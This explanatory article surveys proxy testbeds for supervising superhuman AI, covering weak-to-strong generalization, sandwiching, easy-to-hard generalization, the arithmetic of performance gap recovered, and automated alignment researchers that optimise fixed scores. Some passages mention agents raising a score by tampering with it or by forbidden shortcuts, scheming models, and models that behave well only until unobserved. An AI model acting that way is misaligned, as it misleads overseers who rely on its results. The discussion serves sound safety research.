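# Weak-to-strong generalization and other proxy testbeds as fixed targets for automated alignment research

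## What are proxy testbeds, and why give them to AI researchers?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend. The field is largely experimental, but nobody can yet run the experiment that would matter most, in which people supervise an AI much more capable than they are. Researchers therefore use proxy testbeds, which are experiments that stand in for a problem they cannot test directly. Each testbed has chosen models, data and a score, and researchers hope that a method that raises the score would also help with the problem. Since 2026, some of the researchers working on these testbeds have been AI agents, which work by raising the score.

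### Supervising work that nobody can check

A language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage it does not readily follow instructions. The standard next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely and poorly rated behaviour less likely. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues noted in the OpenAI paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that this works very well while the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. It stops working, in their example, when an assistant writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Users cannot reliably tell whether the code does what they asked for, whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, or whether the code is safe to run. People can still rate the assistant's work, but the ratings no longer reliably separate good behaviour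 from bad.

Human judgements may also be misleading. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that training on human approval favours work that looks right to human judges. The remaining mistakes are then the ones people tend to miss.

This is the problem of superhuman supervision, in which people train or judge an AI whose work they cannot reliably evaluate. It differs from having too much to read, although the two problems may arrive together. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They expect the volume to overwhelm human reviewers long before AI produces things that experts could not understand. An expert with enough time could still work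 through that code, but more time might not help with superhuman work.

A direct test of a method for superhuman supervision would use it to supervise a model whose work people cannot evaluate, then check whether the model came out well behaved. But anyone able to check the work reliably could have supervised the model in the ordinary way, so the test would not be one of superhuman supervision. One could instead skip the check, put the model to use and wait for the consequences. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), Charlie Griffin, also of the AI Security Institute, compares this to finding out that a drug fails when the patient is already dead. A petri-dish experiment harms nobody, but its results may not hold in a patient. Griffin worries that alignment research may have few tests between these extremes. Work on making AI more capable has many. For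 example, a developer can try out a trading system with virtual money before giving it a real account.

Researchers have also lacked suitable models. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that the field was still working "on easy mode", because people could read and understand what models produced. Once they no longer can, Leike expects the work to feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". (An eval is a test of a model, and hill-climbing means repeatedly changing a method and keeping whatever raises its score.) By October, Bodkin and colleagues could quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, on barely looking at raw code any more.

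A proxy testbed gets around the checking problem by using a task whose correct answers the experimenters know but withhold from the supervisor. In the version Burns and colleagues introduced, a small, fairly inaccurate model labels examples, and a much larger model trains on those labels. The small model stands in for the human and the large one for the superhuman AI. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the large model ends up better at the task than the small one, instead of merely copying the small model's mistakes.

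Other testbeds keep people in the weak role, for instance by asking non-experts to reach experts' conclusions with a model's help. Using a weak model instead gives results quickly, and the experiment works with any pair of models and any task with known answers.

Every proxy testbed has disanalogies, or ways it differs from the problem it stands for. Burns and colleagues listed several in their own testbed. For example, their large models had probably met many of the test tasks in some form in the human writing they first trained on, which may have made the right answers easy to elicit. A superhuman AI may have abilities that its training text never showed, and those could be harder to elicit. Some disanalogies are harmless, such as a small model being cheaper than a person. A disanalogy matters if it changes how well a method works, or which methods work at all.

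### Why agents need a score

People planned to automate alignment research before AI could do any of it. In 2023 OpenAI's Superalignment team, which Leike then led with Ilya Sutskever, set out to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", as Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* recounts. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes alignment methods, runs the experiments and iterates on the results. The AARs in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) are copies of Claude, the company's language model. Each can use a place to run code, a forum for sharing findings with the others, storage for its programs, and a server that returns a score.

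*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how a later version works. Five automated alignment researchers (AARs) work in parallel on one fault of a small model, such as its tendency to state falsehoods under pressure. Each reads a literature survey and a leaderboard of the methods tried so far, searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods and writes up its top choice as a short paper. Another AI checks the code for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trains the small model for about half an hour on a single chip, a separate program scores the outcome, and the agent posts the result. It repeats this loop for up to 48 hours.

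AI agents could supply labour that alignment research lacks. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), the technical account of Anthropic's experiment, that alignment has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Agents are easy to run in large numbers, and Chen and colleagues estimate that the AI behind one AAR costs roughly $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. But a single search in their study yields around 150 scored methods, each with its own code and training run. If a person had to decide whether each change was an improvement, most of the saving would be lost. A testbed's score lets the agents check this automatically.

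Much research comes with no such verdict. Bowkis and colleagues, borrowing a distinction from Leike, place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria of success, and experts agree on whether someone has met them. Fuzzy tasks, such as working out what a research paper implies, lack such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, which people can do without being able to specify how. The difficult ones are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled, until experiments eventually showed they were wrong.

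Alignment research has many of these harder fuzzy tasks. Researchers can't observe in advance whether a model will misbehave once in use, so someone has to judge what indirect measurements imply. According to Leike, Anthropic spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. Leike still thought automation could go ahead, because researchers had already found ways to score work in several areas of alignment, including weak-to-strong generalization.

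For now, people choose the score that agents work to raise. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects agents to do a lot of experimental work towards a given measure fairly soon, because it takes much the same skills as research on making AI more capable. Designing the measure is often the hardest part, and Cotton-Barratt groups it with theory, which is harder to automate because there is no verifiable sign of progress.

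### From a research field to one number

Scalable oversight shows how much this arrangement leaves out, because the term covers a broad field. Bodkin and colleagues quote two standard definitions that differ: one from 2016 about making good use of limited human oversight, and one from 2022 about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes techniques as different as giving the weaker overseer more computing power and having several capable systems debate one another, and cautions that these might not scale to superhuman systems.

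A server cannot score an agent's work on scalable oversight as a whole, so Anthropic used weak-to-strong supervision as a proxy. In the 2016 definition of scalable oversight, human attention is the scarce resource, but the proxy does not capture this scarcity because a small model can label as many examples as anyone wants. The proxy fits the 2022 definition better, though still loosely. Burns and colleagues had distinguished their approach from scalable oversight, which tries to improve the supervision itself; they left the supervision weak and hoped that the student would generalise beyond it. Wen and colleagues allowed both kinds of method, including one in which the strong model writes critiques to help the weak one.

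Wen and colleagues built three sets of questions with two possible answers each: which of two chat replies people would prefer, whether a piece of mathematics is correct, and whether a piece of code is correct. The agents iteratively improved their methods on the chat questions alone, because they had found ways to answer the other two sets without using the weak supervisor or the strong model's abilities. The team chose Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. Both models are free to download, and they have about half a billion and four billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), respectively. The difference in their abilities left room for the student to improve, and both were small enough for a training run to take less than two hours. The team measured success by performance gap recovered (PGR), which runs from 0, when the student does no better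 than its supervisor, to 1, when it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers.

These choices are sensible ways to keep experiments fast, make cheating hard, and leave room for improvement. But nobody picked a half-billion-parameter chat model because its mistakes resemble the ones people would make when judging a superhuman AI.

The agents also could not change the choices. A fixed testbed is a proxy testbed whose models, data and score the researcher, human or AI, may optimise against but not change. Burns and colleagues regarded their own setup as provisional and called for repeated redesign to bring it closer to the real problem, but an AAR that noticed a disanalogy could at most mention it on the forum. The restriction makes sense because an agent that could edit its score could raise it without doing any research, and Anthropic concludes that automated researchers will need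 evaluations they cannot tamper with. However, it also means that a flaw in the testbed remains for the whole search, while hundreds of hours of effort go into finding whatever scores best on the flawed testbed.

### What a method could inherit

In April 2026 Anthropic's agents reported a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers. Methods that agents find by optimising such a number may fail where the testbed differs from supervising superhuman models. Griffin thinks disagreements about automated alignment may depend on a broader question, namely how far research that looks good on measurable goals makes progress on goals that are hard to measure. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck of alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evals that agents can optimise without overfitting, that is, without finding tricks that work only on those evals.

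"Inherit" could mean several things. To distinguish them, suppose method A scores 0.9 on a testbed and method B scores 0.7.

Perhaps the testbed inflates both scores, and A would recover only 0.5 of the gap and B 0.3 when humans supervise a real superhuman model. Burns and colleagues thought the disanalogies in their own setup might have this effect. An agent that kept A and dropped B would still have made the right choice. The inflated score would do harm later if somebody relied on the 0.9 when deciding whether a powerful model is safe to release.

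Suppose instead that the real figures were 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B. The testbed would then rank the methods wrongly, and an agent that keeps the top scorer would discard the better one. This happens when a disanalogy helps some methods more than others. For example, Burns and colleagues conjectured that if a large model's training text included similar tasks, prompting (giving the model instructions or examples without training it further) may benefit more than fine-tuning does. Agents searching on such a testbed would tend towards prompting, for a reason that might not hold for a superhuman AI.

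A blind spot is a failure that matters in the real problem but cannot occur in the testbed, so the scores of A and B do not reflect whether either method would prevent it. Scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues its own aim, is a plausible candidate. A four-billion-parameter model that has only learned to predict text is a poor stand-in for a schemer, so the testbed does not penalize a method that would fail to stop one. Bowkis and colleagues observe that current models are often easy to catch misbehaving because they tend to state their intentions in their written reasoning. More advanced models may have strategies that are harder to detect.

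These faults need different remedies. An inflated score does little harm to someone who knows roughly how much to subtract. A second testbed with different disanalogies might expose a wrong ranking. But a blind spot can persist through any number of testbeds that share it, until someone does the fuzzy task of thinking of the missing failure and builds an experiment in which it can happen.

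## How is the supervision of superhuman AI turned into an experiment?

Researchers use three main designs to simulate the supervision of superhuman AI. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weak language model stands in for the human and a stronger one for the superhuman AI. In sandwiching, the supervisors are people who know less about the task than the model does. In easy-to-hard generalization, people supervise the model reliably, but only on easy questions, and researchers then test it on hard ones.

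### The weak-to-strong procedure

Suppose the task is to say whether a proposed answer to a science question is right. The experimenters start with a large set of questions and answers for which they have correct labels. The procedure of Burns and colleagues then runs as follows:

1. They split the set into two halves.
2. They train a small pretrained model on the first half, with the correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
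3. The weak supervisor labels the second half. Its labels are probabilities, such as a 70% chance that an answer is right, and some of them point the wrong way.
4. They train a large pretrained model on the second half, using only the supervisor's labels. This is the strong student.
5. They train another copy of the large model on correct labels. This is the strong ceiling, which shows what the large model can do with good supervision.
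6. They test all three models on further questions, against the correct answers.

Although the experiment is about bad supervision, the supervisor is trained on correct labels. It learns what the task is but cannot do it well, much as a person might know what makes code safe but be unable to tell whether a million lines of it are safe. Its mistakes depend on the question, and Burns and colleagues point out that such mistakes are much harder to deal with than ones scattered at random.

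Later work has largely kept this recipe, as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes, with some variations. For example, *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) skipped step 2 and used small chat models as released.

Step 4 trains the student to reproduce the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, and with unlimited data the student should end up as a perfect copy of its supervisor. Burns and colleagues hoped it would instead outdo the supervisor, because the large model would already have a good grasp of the task from its pretraining and the labels would only need to show it which task to do. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with freely downloadable models, describes the same idea in Bayesian terms. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, because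 the rules of thumb produced them. But the student starts with a stronger leaning towards the truth than towards those rules, and limited training may not overturn it.

This leaning can fade during training. In one of Burns and colleagues' tasks, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within one pass through the training data. Stopping when accuracy peaks would help, but finding the peak requires correct labels, which nobody will have for superhuman work. Burns and colleagues measured the benefit anyway (about 15 percentage points of the gap on language tasks) and described using correct labels this way as cheating rather than as a method.

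### The arithmetic of PGR

The score compares the student's gain over its supervisor with the ceiling's gain:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has gained 10 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 0.5. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor. It can also exceed 1, because the ceiling is the large model's score after one way of training on correct labels, and the model could score higher if trained another way.

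Dividing by the gap makes tasks of different difficulty comparable, but it also magnifies noise. With the figures above, an error of one point in the student's accuracy moves PGR by 0.05. If the three accuracies were 60%, 61% and 62%, PGR would again be 0.5, but the same one-point error would change it to 0 or 1. In general, the resulting error in PGR is the error in the student's accuracy divided by the gap, and errors in the other two accuracies add to it.

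Even a fairly wide gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling noticeably enlarges the error bar on PGR. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports a student with an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 and a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042. Dividing by the gap of about 21 points made the error bar almost five times as large.

Small test sets make this worse. On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, Shi and colleagues' supervisor scored 11.4% and their ceiling scored 19.6%. With a gap of only 8.2 points, each problem changed the PGR by about 2.4 percentage points. One of their students scored 21.2%, eight problems more than the ceiling, which gave it a PGR of 119.5%. A lead of eight problems in 500 could easily be luck, but the PGR makes it look as if weak supervision clearly beat correct labels.

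When the ceiling barely outperforms the supervisor, PGR means very little. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which of two replies people prefer. One student reached a PGR of 1,537.5%, while another, which fell below its supervisor, scored −1,315.4%. The first student's gain over the supervisor was about 15 times the ceiling's. If that student gained 1.5 percentage points, the ceiling had beaten the supervisor by only about a tenth of a point. Le and colleagues also report gains in accuracy, which do not have this problem. EleutherAI excluded four of its 25 datasets from its results because supervisor, student and ceiling were all almost perfect on them, leaving no gap to recover. The large gap that Wen and colleagues wanted between the two models in their agents' testbed reduces this noise.

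PGR also depends on which ceiling the experimenters choose. In a side experiment on recognising photographs, Burns and colleagues used one supervisor, which was right 56.6% of the time, with two different students:

| | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller gap | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| Larger gap | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

The more accurate student has the lower PGR because its ceiling is much higher, so selecting by PGR would favor the less accurate student.

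PGR also depends on how well the ceiling was trained. Suppose the ceiling in the first example reached 80% only because the experimenters trained it carelessly, and better training would bring it to 90%. The student's PGR would then fall from 0.5 to 0.33, although the student had not changed. Conversely, if a researcher improves the student's training but not the ceiling's, a technique that helps as much with good labels as with bad ones will look like progress on weak supervision. In one case, Burns and colleagues found that extra training on the text of conversations helped both their students and models trained on correct labels, so they gave the ceiling the same extra training before calculating PGR. A testbed that keeps its ceiling fixed doesn't allow for this correction.

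Setting PGR's zero at the weak model's performance is also a choice. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, object to measuring gains relative to the weak model, because in their experiments a large model without any training greatly outperformed a small model with it. Suppose that in the first example the large model already got 68% right before training. PGR would still be 0.5, but the supervisor's labels would have added only 2 of the 12 points between the untrained model and the ceiling. In some of Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, large students trained on very weak supervisors' labels did worse than the same models without any training.

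*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) tests whether the weak supervisor was worth using by comparing the student with a copy of the strong model trained directly on whatever correct labels are available. If that copy does better, training on the supervisor's labels wasted computing power. PGR cannot show this, because a student may recover much of the gap and still do worse than the copy.

### The results of 2023

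Burns and colleagues used a series of models related to GPT-4. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. Below, "GPT-2-level" means a small model from this series, not GPT-2 itself. They tested the models on three kinds of task: 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense; chess puzzles, where the model must find the best move; and reward modelling, or predicting which of two chatbot answers a person preferred.

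Students beat their supervisors in almost every case, but by very different amounts. On the language tasks, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap. On chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Chess PGR improved when the experimenters used a chain of models, each labelling data for a somewhat larger one. In reward modelling, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. The extra training on conversations raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

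The poor result matters most for alignment because developers use reward models to train chatbots. Wen and colleagues' agents later improved their methods on the same task, predicting preferences between chat replies.

The best result came from a change to the training target, the confidence loss. Ordinarily the student's target for each question is the supervisor's label. With the confidence loss, the target is a mixture of that label and the student's own current answer, rounded to a definite yes (1) or no (0):

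target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's rounded answer

Suppose the supervisor assigns a probability of 0.3 to an answer being right, the student currently assigns 0.8, and α is 0.75, the value Burns and colleagues used for their largest students. The target is then 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Ordinary training would pull the student's estimate down towards 0.3, but the confidence loss moves it slightly up, towards 0.825. The weight α starts at 0 and rises during the first fifth of training, so early on the student learns mainly from the labels.

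This method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. As intended, the students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

But the gain depended on model size. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training. EleutherAI tested it with a half-billion-parameter supervisor and an eight-billion-parameter student and found that it helped on 16 of 21 datasets, too weak a result to rule out chance. A researcher limited to a fixed pair of small models might well have discarded the method that did best on large ones.

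The experimenters had also balanced the datasets so that about half the labels were yes, and the method used this by rounding exactly half the student's answers in each batch to yes. This made little difference in most cases but helped significantly in a few. People supervising a superhuman AI would not usually know in advance what share of its answers is right.

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked their student models against the correct answers many times while developing their methods, so some of their choices may have suited the particular test questions. As a safeguard, they held out GPT-4 and about half the language tasks throughout the project, and adjusted the settings of their methods only on smaller models. The GPT-4 results therefore show that the methods carried over to a larger model than any they were tuned on, though it came from the same series and was tested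 on the same kinds of question.

### Sandwiching

Sandwiching is older than the weak-to-strong procedure and keeps people in the experiment. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed it in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021), before anyone had tried it. Cotra started from the observation that the language model GPT-3 had learned more about illness than the people one might ask on Reddit, but did not give the best advice it could because it tended to continue a text the way a random internet user might. Compared with those users, it was potentially superhuman on this one subject, and getting good advice out of it was a small version of the problem of supervising superhuman AI.

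In a sandwiching experiment, the model's ability lies between those of two groups of people. Experts first train the model on a task, which sets the standard. Then people who know less than the model try to reach the same standard without the experts. Cotra gives three examples:

- People who cannot program try to train a model to write short programs as well as software engineers could train it.
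- People who know very little economics or physics do the same for long answers to questions in those fields.
- People who speak only English or only French, perhaps with a dictionary, do the same for translation between the two.

The non-experts may use other models, for instance to explain technical terms, or split the problem among many people. They cannot get help from the experts, because there will be no experts to turn to when a model outperforms everyone. In the comments on the post, Cotra agreed with a reader that neither the experts nor any data from them should be used in training, and called this a major goal of the design.

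The same reader doubted that the problem would be easy to solve, because people have faced it for centuries. For example, a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve but knows no law depends on a lawyer who does not know the business. The owner would usually get a better contract if they were also a legal expert. If the reader is right, a sandwiching experiment is at least a serious test, because its difficulty does not come from the peculiarities of language models.

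Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into a protocol with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts try to get the model to do a task well until they are convinced they have succeeded. Experts then judge whether they are right. In the outer loop, researchers revise the method and start again. They hope to find methods that let non-experts succeed on their first attempt, on many tasks, without the experts' verdict.

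In their own, simpler experiment, participants could only chat with the model, not train it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. The model, a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, helped them with two multiple-choice tests. MMLU has exam questions from high school to professional level. QuALITY has questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The participants were non-experts because they had only five minutes per question, not because they lacked education.

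Five people took each test. They answered 100 questions with the model's help and then 100 others without it. The accuracies were:

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

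People and the model together did better than either alone. Bowman and colleagues did not calculate a PGR, but one can be computed by treating unaided people as the weak baseline and experts as the ceiling. By that measure, individuals using the model recovered about 0.55 of the gap on MMLU and 0.63 on QuALITY. These figures are not comparable with those of Burns and colleagues, whose ceiling was a model.

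The averages leave out one participant from each test. These two had scored 84% and 89% without help, well above the model, so including them would have violated the assumption that the people know less than the model. The exclusion is reasonable, but it makes cases where a model's help is useless harder to see. It also shows that keeping people in the weak role takes work, whereas a small model is weak by construction.

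Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which was another departure from the protocol. This let them find out which ways of questioning the model worked, such as asking about each option separately and resetting the conversation in between. Their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work, so they probably learned little about the subject matter. But the feedback removed one of the hardest parts of superhuman supervision, knowing when a method has become reliable enough to trust.

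The participants' confidence suggests that this part would have been difficult. With the model's help, their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%. When their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. They sometimes believed plausible but false claims because they did not know enough to check them. In the 2023 weak-to-strong procedure, the student cannot mislead the supervisor in this way, because the supervisor finishes labelling before the student's training begins.

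Cotra had suggested that a project without people in it probably would not count, because a task that needs no human feedback is unlikely to be fuzzy enough. Weak-to-strong experiments leave people out to gain speed. A server can score a trained student at any hour, while Bowman and colleagues had to recruit, instruct and pay ten people to get results on a few hundred questions. Sandwiching is therefore a poor fit for agents that try hundreds of methods.

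### Easy-to-hard generalization

In both designs so far, the supervision is unreliable on the test questions. But people can supervise a superhuman AI well on tasks that are easy enough for them. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) bases its analogy on this, training a model on people's reliable labels for easy tasks and testing it on hard ones. One version trains a verifier, a model that judges answers, on easy problems and then uses its judgements to train another model on hard ones.

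A weak-to-strong student trains on questions of every difficulty, some with wrong labels, while an easy-to-hard student trains only on correctly labeled questions, none of them hard, so the two can fail in different ways. Burns and colleagues tried both and thought it unclear which was closer to the real problem of supervising superhuman AI.

Hase and colleagues trained models of up to 70 billion parameters on easy questions, such as high-school science, and tested them on harder ones, such as college science. Their score, supervision gap recovered, resembles PGR, but its baseline is the untrained large model instead of a weak one. The score is 0% if easy training data adds nothing and 100% if it works as well as hard training data. It was usually between 70% and 100%. Easy data could even be the better choice when hard questions cost more to label or were labeled less accurately.

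Later results are less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated the difficulty of each question from the answers of thousands of language models, sorted six datasets into ten levels, and trained models on one level at a time. Training helped most at neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank at more distant levels, where training sometimes made the model worse. Burns and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in chess, where training on easy puzzles improved results on average but left results on the hardest puzzles unchanged or slightly worse.

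Part of the disagreement may come from how difficulty is defined. Hase and colleagues relied mostly on human measures, such as school grade, and Kordi and colleagues found that these barely correlate with what models find difficult. Questions that are easy for people may therefore include many that are hard for a model, which would make the step to "hard" questions smaller than it looks. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues got similar results with a model-based measure.

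The human measure of difficulty is the relevant one for superhuman supervision, because it determines which questions people can label. But the gap in difficulty would be much larger than the one between high school and college, and Hase and colleagues also saw signs of a decline when the gap was large.

### What each setup fixes

Anyone who uses one of these designs as a fixed testbed accepts the following choices along with it.

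| | Weak-to-strong generalization | Sandwiching | Easy-to-hard generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who plays the human | A small language model | People who lack the knowledge or time to do the task well | People, who label only easy questions |
| Who plays the superhuman AI | A larger language model | A model that knows more than those people and less than experts | A model that faces harder questions than it trained on |
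| Source of supervision errors | The small model's lack of ability | Gaps in people's knowledge, and false claims by the model that they believe | Missing labels on hard questions, rather than wrong ones |
| Source of ground truth | Datasets with known answers | Experts, or an existing answer key | Known answers to the hard questions |
| Score | PGR | Accuracy, compared with people alone, the model alone and experts | Accuracy on hard questions, or supervision gap recovered |
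| What it leaves out | The mistakes people make, the ease with which a superhuman AI might imitate them, and abilities that its training text never showed | AI that outperforms every expert, and AI that behaves well only until it has an opportunity not to | Mistaken labels, and tasks so hard that nobody can mark the answers |

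## How do these experiments differ from the real problem, and how much does it matter?

Burns and colleagues named two ways their weak-to-strong procedure differs from the real problem. A superhuman AI may imitate its supervisor's mistakes more easily than their student models did, and its abilities may be harder to bring out. Both differences would make the 2023 results too optimistic. The design also differs in that the experimenters know the right answers, most tasks are yes-or-no questions, the supervisor makes a small model's mistakes rather than a person's, and the student has no aims of its own. Researchers have since measured how much several of these differences matter, mostly by changing the experiment and comparing the results.

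### Imitating the supervisor

Suppose a person labels code as safe or unsafe and sometimes misses a subtle flaw. A model can fit these labels by working out whether the code is safe or by predicting what the person would say. Predicting the person fits better because it reproduces the mistakes too. What the model learns depends partly on which of these is salient to it, meaning that it will pick it up after only a little training. An AI that has read a lot of human writing will probably be very good at predicting human opinions. Burns and colleagues call this problem imitation saliency.

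The student models in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" had learned to predict human text rather than the outputs of smaller models, so they had no practice predicting the mistakes of their small-model supervisors. A student that cannot easily predict its supervisor's mistakes is more likely to learn the correct answers, which raises the performance gap recovered (PGR). This advantage may disappear when humans are the supervisors, because students trained on human text have had practice predicting human mistakes.

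The results fit this account. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, even though a larger student has more capacity to fit whatever labels it trains on. The students still copied some mistakes. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right, and the actual students often agreed noticeably more than that. On mathematics problems, Shi and colleagues saw strong students overfit substantially to wrong labels, so how hard the errors are to imitate also depends on the task.

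To see what happens when imitation is trivial, Burns and colleagues included the supervisor's answer in every question. Average PGR on the language tasks fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, which mixes the student's own answers into its training target. The confidence loss's lead shrank from about 0.6 to about 0.04, which is smaller than its error bar of 0.108. This is an extreme case, since a superhuman AI would have to infer the human verdict instead of reading it in the question. The true effect could lie anywhere between the results with and without the added answers.

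Burns and colleagues tested whether it matters if a student can predict its supervisor's mistakes. They took one model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) on a set of science questions, and trained simple linear classifiers on them to act as supervisor and student. The supervisor used only some of the numbers and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly, and it hardly improved on the supervisor's accuracy. When they replaced the supervisor's mistakes with an equal number of random ones, which have no pattern to learn, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they instead added random mistakes to the supervisor's own, the student filtered out the random ones but kept the supervisor's, and ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the addition.

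Imitation saliency could therefore change which methods look worth keeping. Burns and colleagues tried several standard ways of stopping a model from fitting its labels too closely, such as limiting how much training can alter it, and saw no significant benefit. A researcher choosing methods by PGR would drop these techniques, but Burns and colleagues note that they may matter more when the student can fit weak labels well.

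### What the student has already read

The other disanalogy Burns and colleagues named is pretraining leakage, meaning that the human writing used to pretrain their student models probably included the test tasks. Simple science questions like those in one of their datasets almost certainly appeared there. Superhuman abilities would have to come from another source, such as reinforcement learning, and may be harder to elicit.

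Leakage could also favour some methods over others. On seven language tasks, Burns and colleagues prompted their students with five examples labelled by the supervisor. For the largest students, this worked at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, although fine-tuning with the confidence loss usually worked best. If prompting benefits more from leakage than fine-tuning does, as they conjecture, it would perform worse by comparison without leakage. Leakage could also have contributed to the improvement in their reward models from extra training on conversations. People or stronger models may have written some of the replies, so the students could have learned from the text what a good reply looks like.

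The photograph experiment mentioned earlier tested this. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were built on DINO, a family of models that learn from images without labels, so they had never seen a photograph with its category attached. Burns and colleagues left the DINO models unchanged and trained a linear classifier on their outputs, using 40,000 photographs labelled by AlexNet. The students still recovered about half the gap, so weak-to-strong generalization can happen without leakage. The experiment can't show how much leakage adds to the language results, because there was no leaky version to compare it with. It also doesn't test an ability beyond human reach, since people sort photographs easily.

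Pretraining clearly matters, with or without leakage. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used published snapshots from throughout the pretraining of two language models with about seven billion parameters each, 154 from one and 317 from the other. They trained a classifier on each snapshot to judge which replies were more helpful or harmless, using labels from a one-billion-parameter supervisor. The earliest snapshots did not beat the supervisor. Later ones did, and then performance levelled off. Snapshots did better when a linear classifier could more accurately read helpfulness or harmlessness from their activations; in one case, this accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in performance between snapshots.

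Their mathematical model suggests why. If pretraining has already brought the student close enough to the truth, its expected squared distance from the truth heads towards a level of at most

noise + 2φ²/μ²

φ bounds how far the supervisor's systematic errors pull training off course, μ measures how strongly the truth pulls it back, and the noise comes from training on one example at a time. Doubling φ quadruples the second term. Without relevant pretraining, the student in this model learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. We can't tell from the snapshots whether a model has seen the task or has only formed useful concepts. If a superhuman AI stored some ability in a form that was hard to read out, labels that worked well in the testbed might achieve very little.

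### Whose mistakes?

A supervisor's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well it will teach. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same number of mistakes in different places, and PGR varied widely between them. Students quickly learned the pattern when the mistakes fell on the longest questions, but often kept improving throughout training when the mistakes were random. A person who is right as often as a small model could therefore be a much better or worse supervisor.

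Different models share more of their errors than different people do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites earlier research that puts the typical range for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. If ten equally good forecasters have errors that correlate at 0.2, averaging their forecasts leaves about 28% of a single forecaster's error variance. At 0.77 it leaves about 79%. Human supervisors could therefore gain a lot by pooling their labels, which a testbed with one small supervisor doesn't capture. But these correlations were measured within each group, not between people and models, so a small model's mistakes might still resemble a typical person's.

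How much the supervisor's mistakes overlap with the student's also matters. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this overlap as

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

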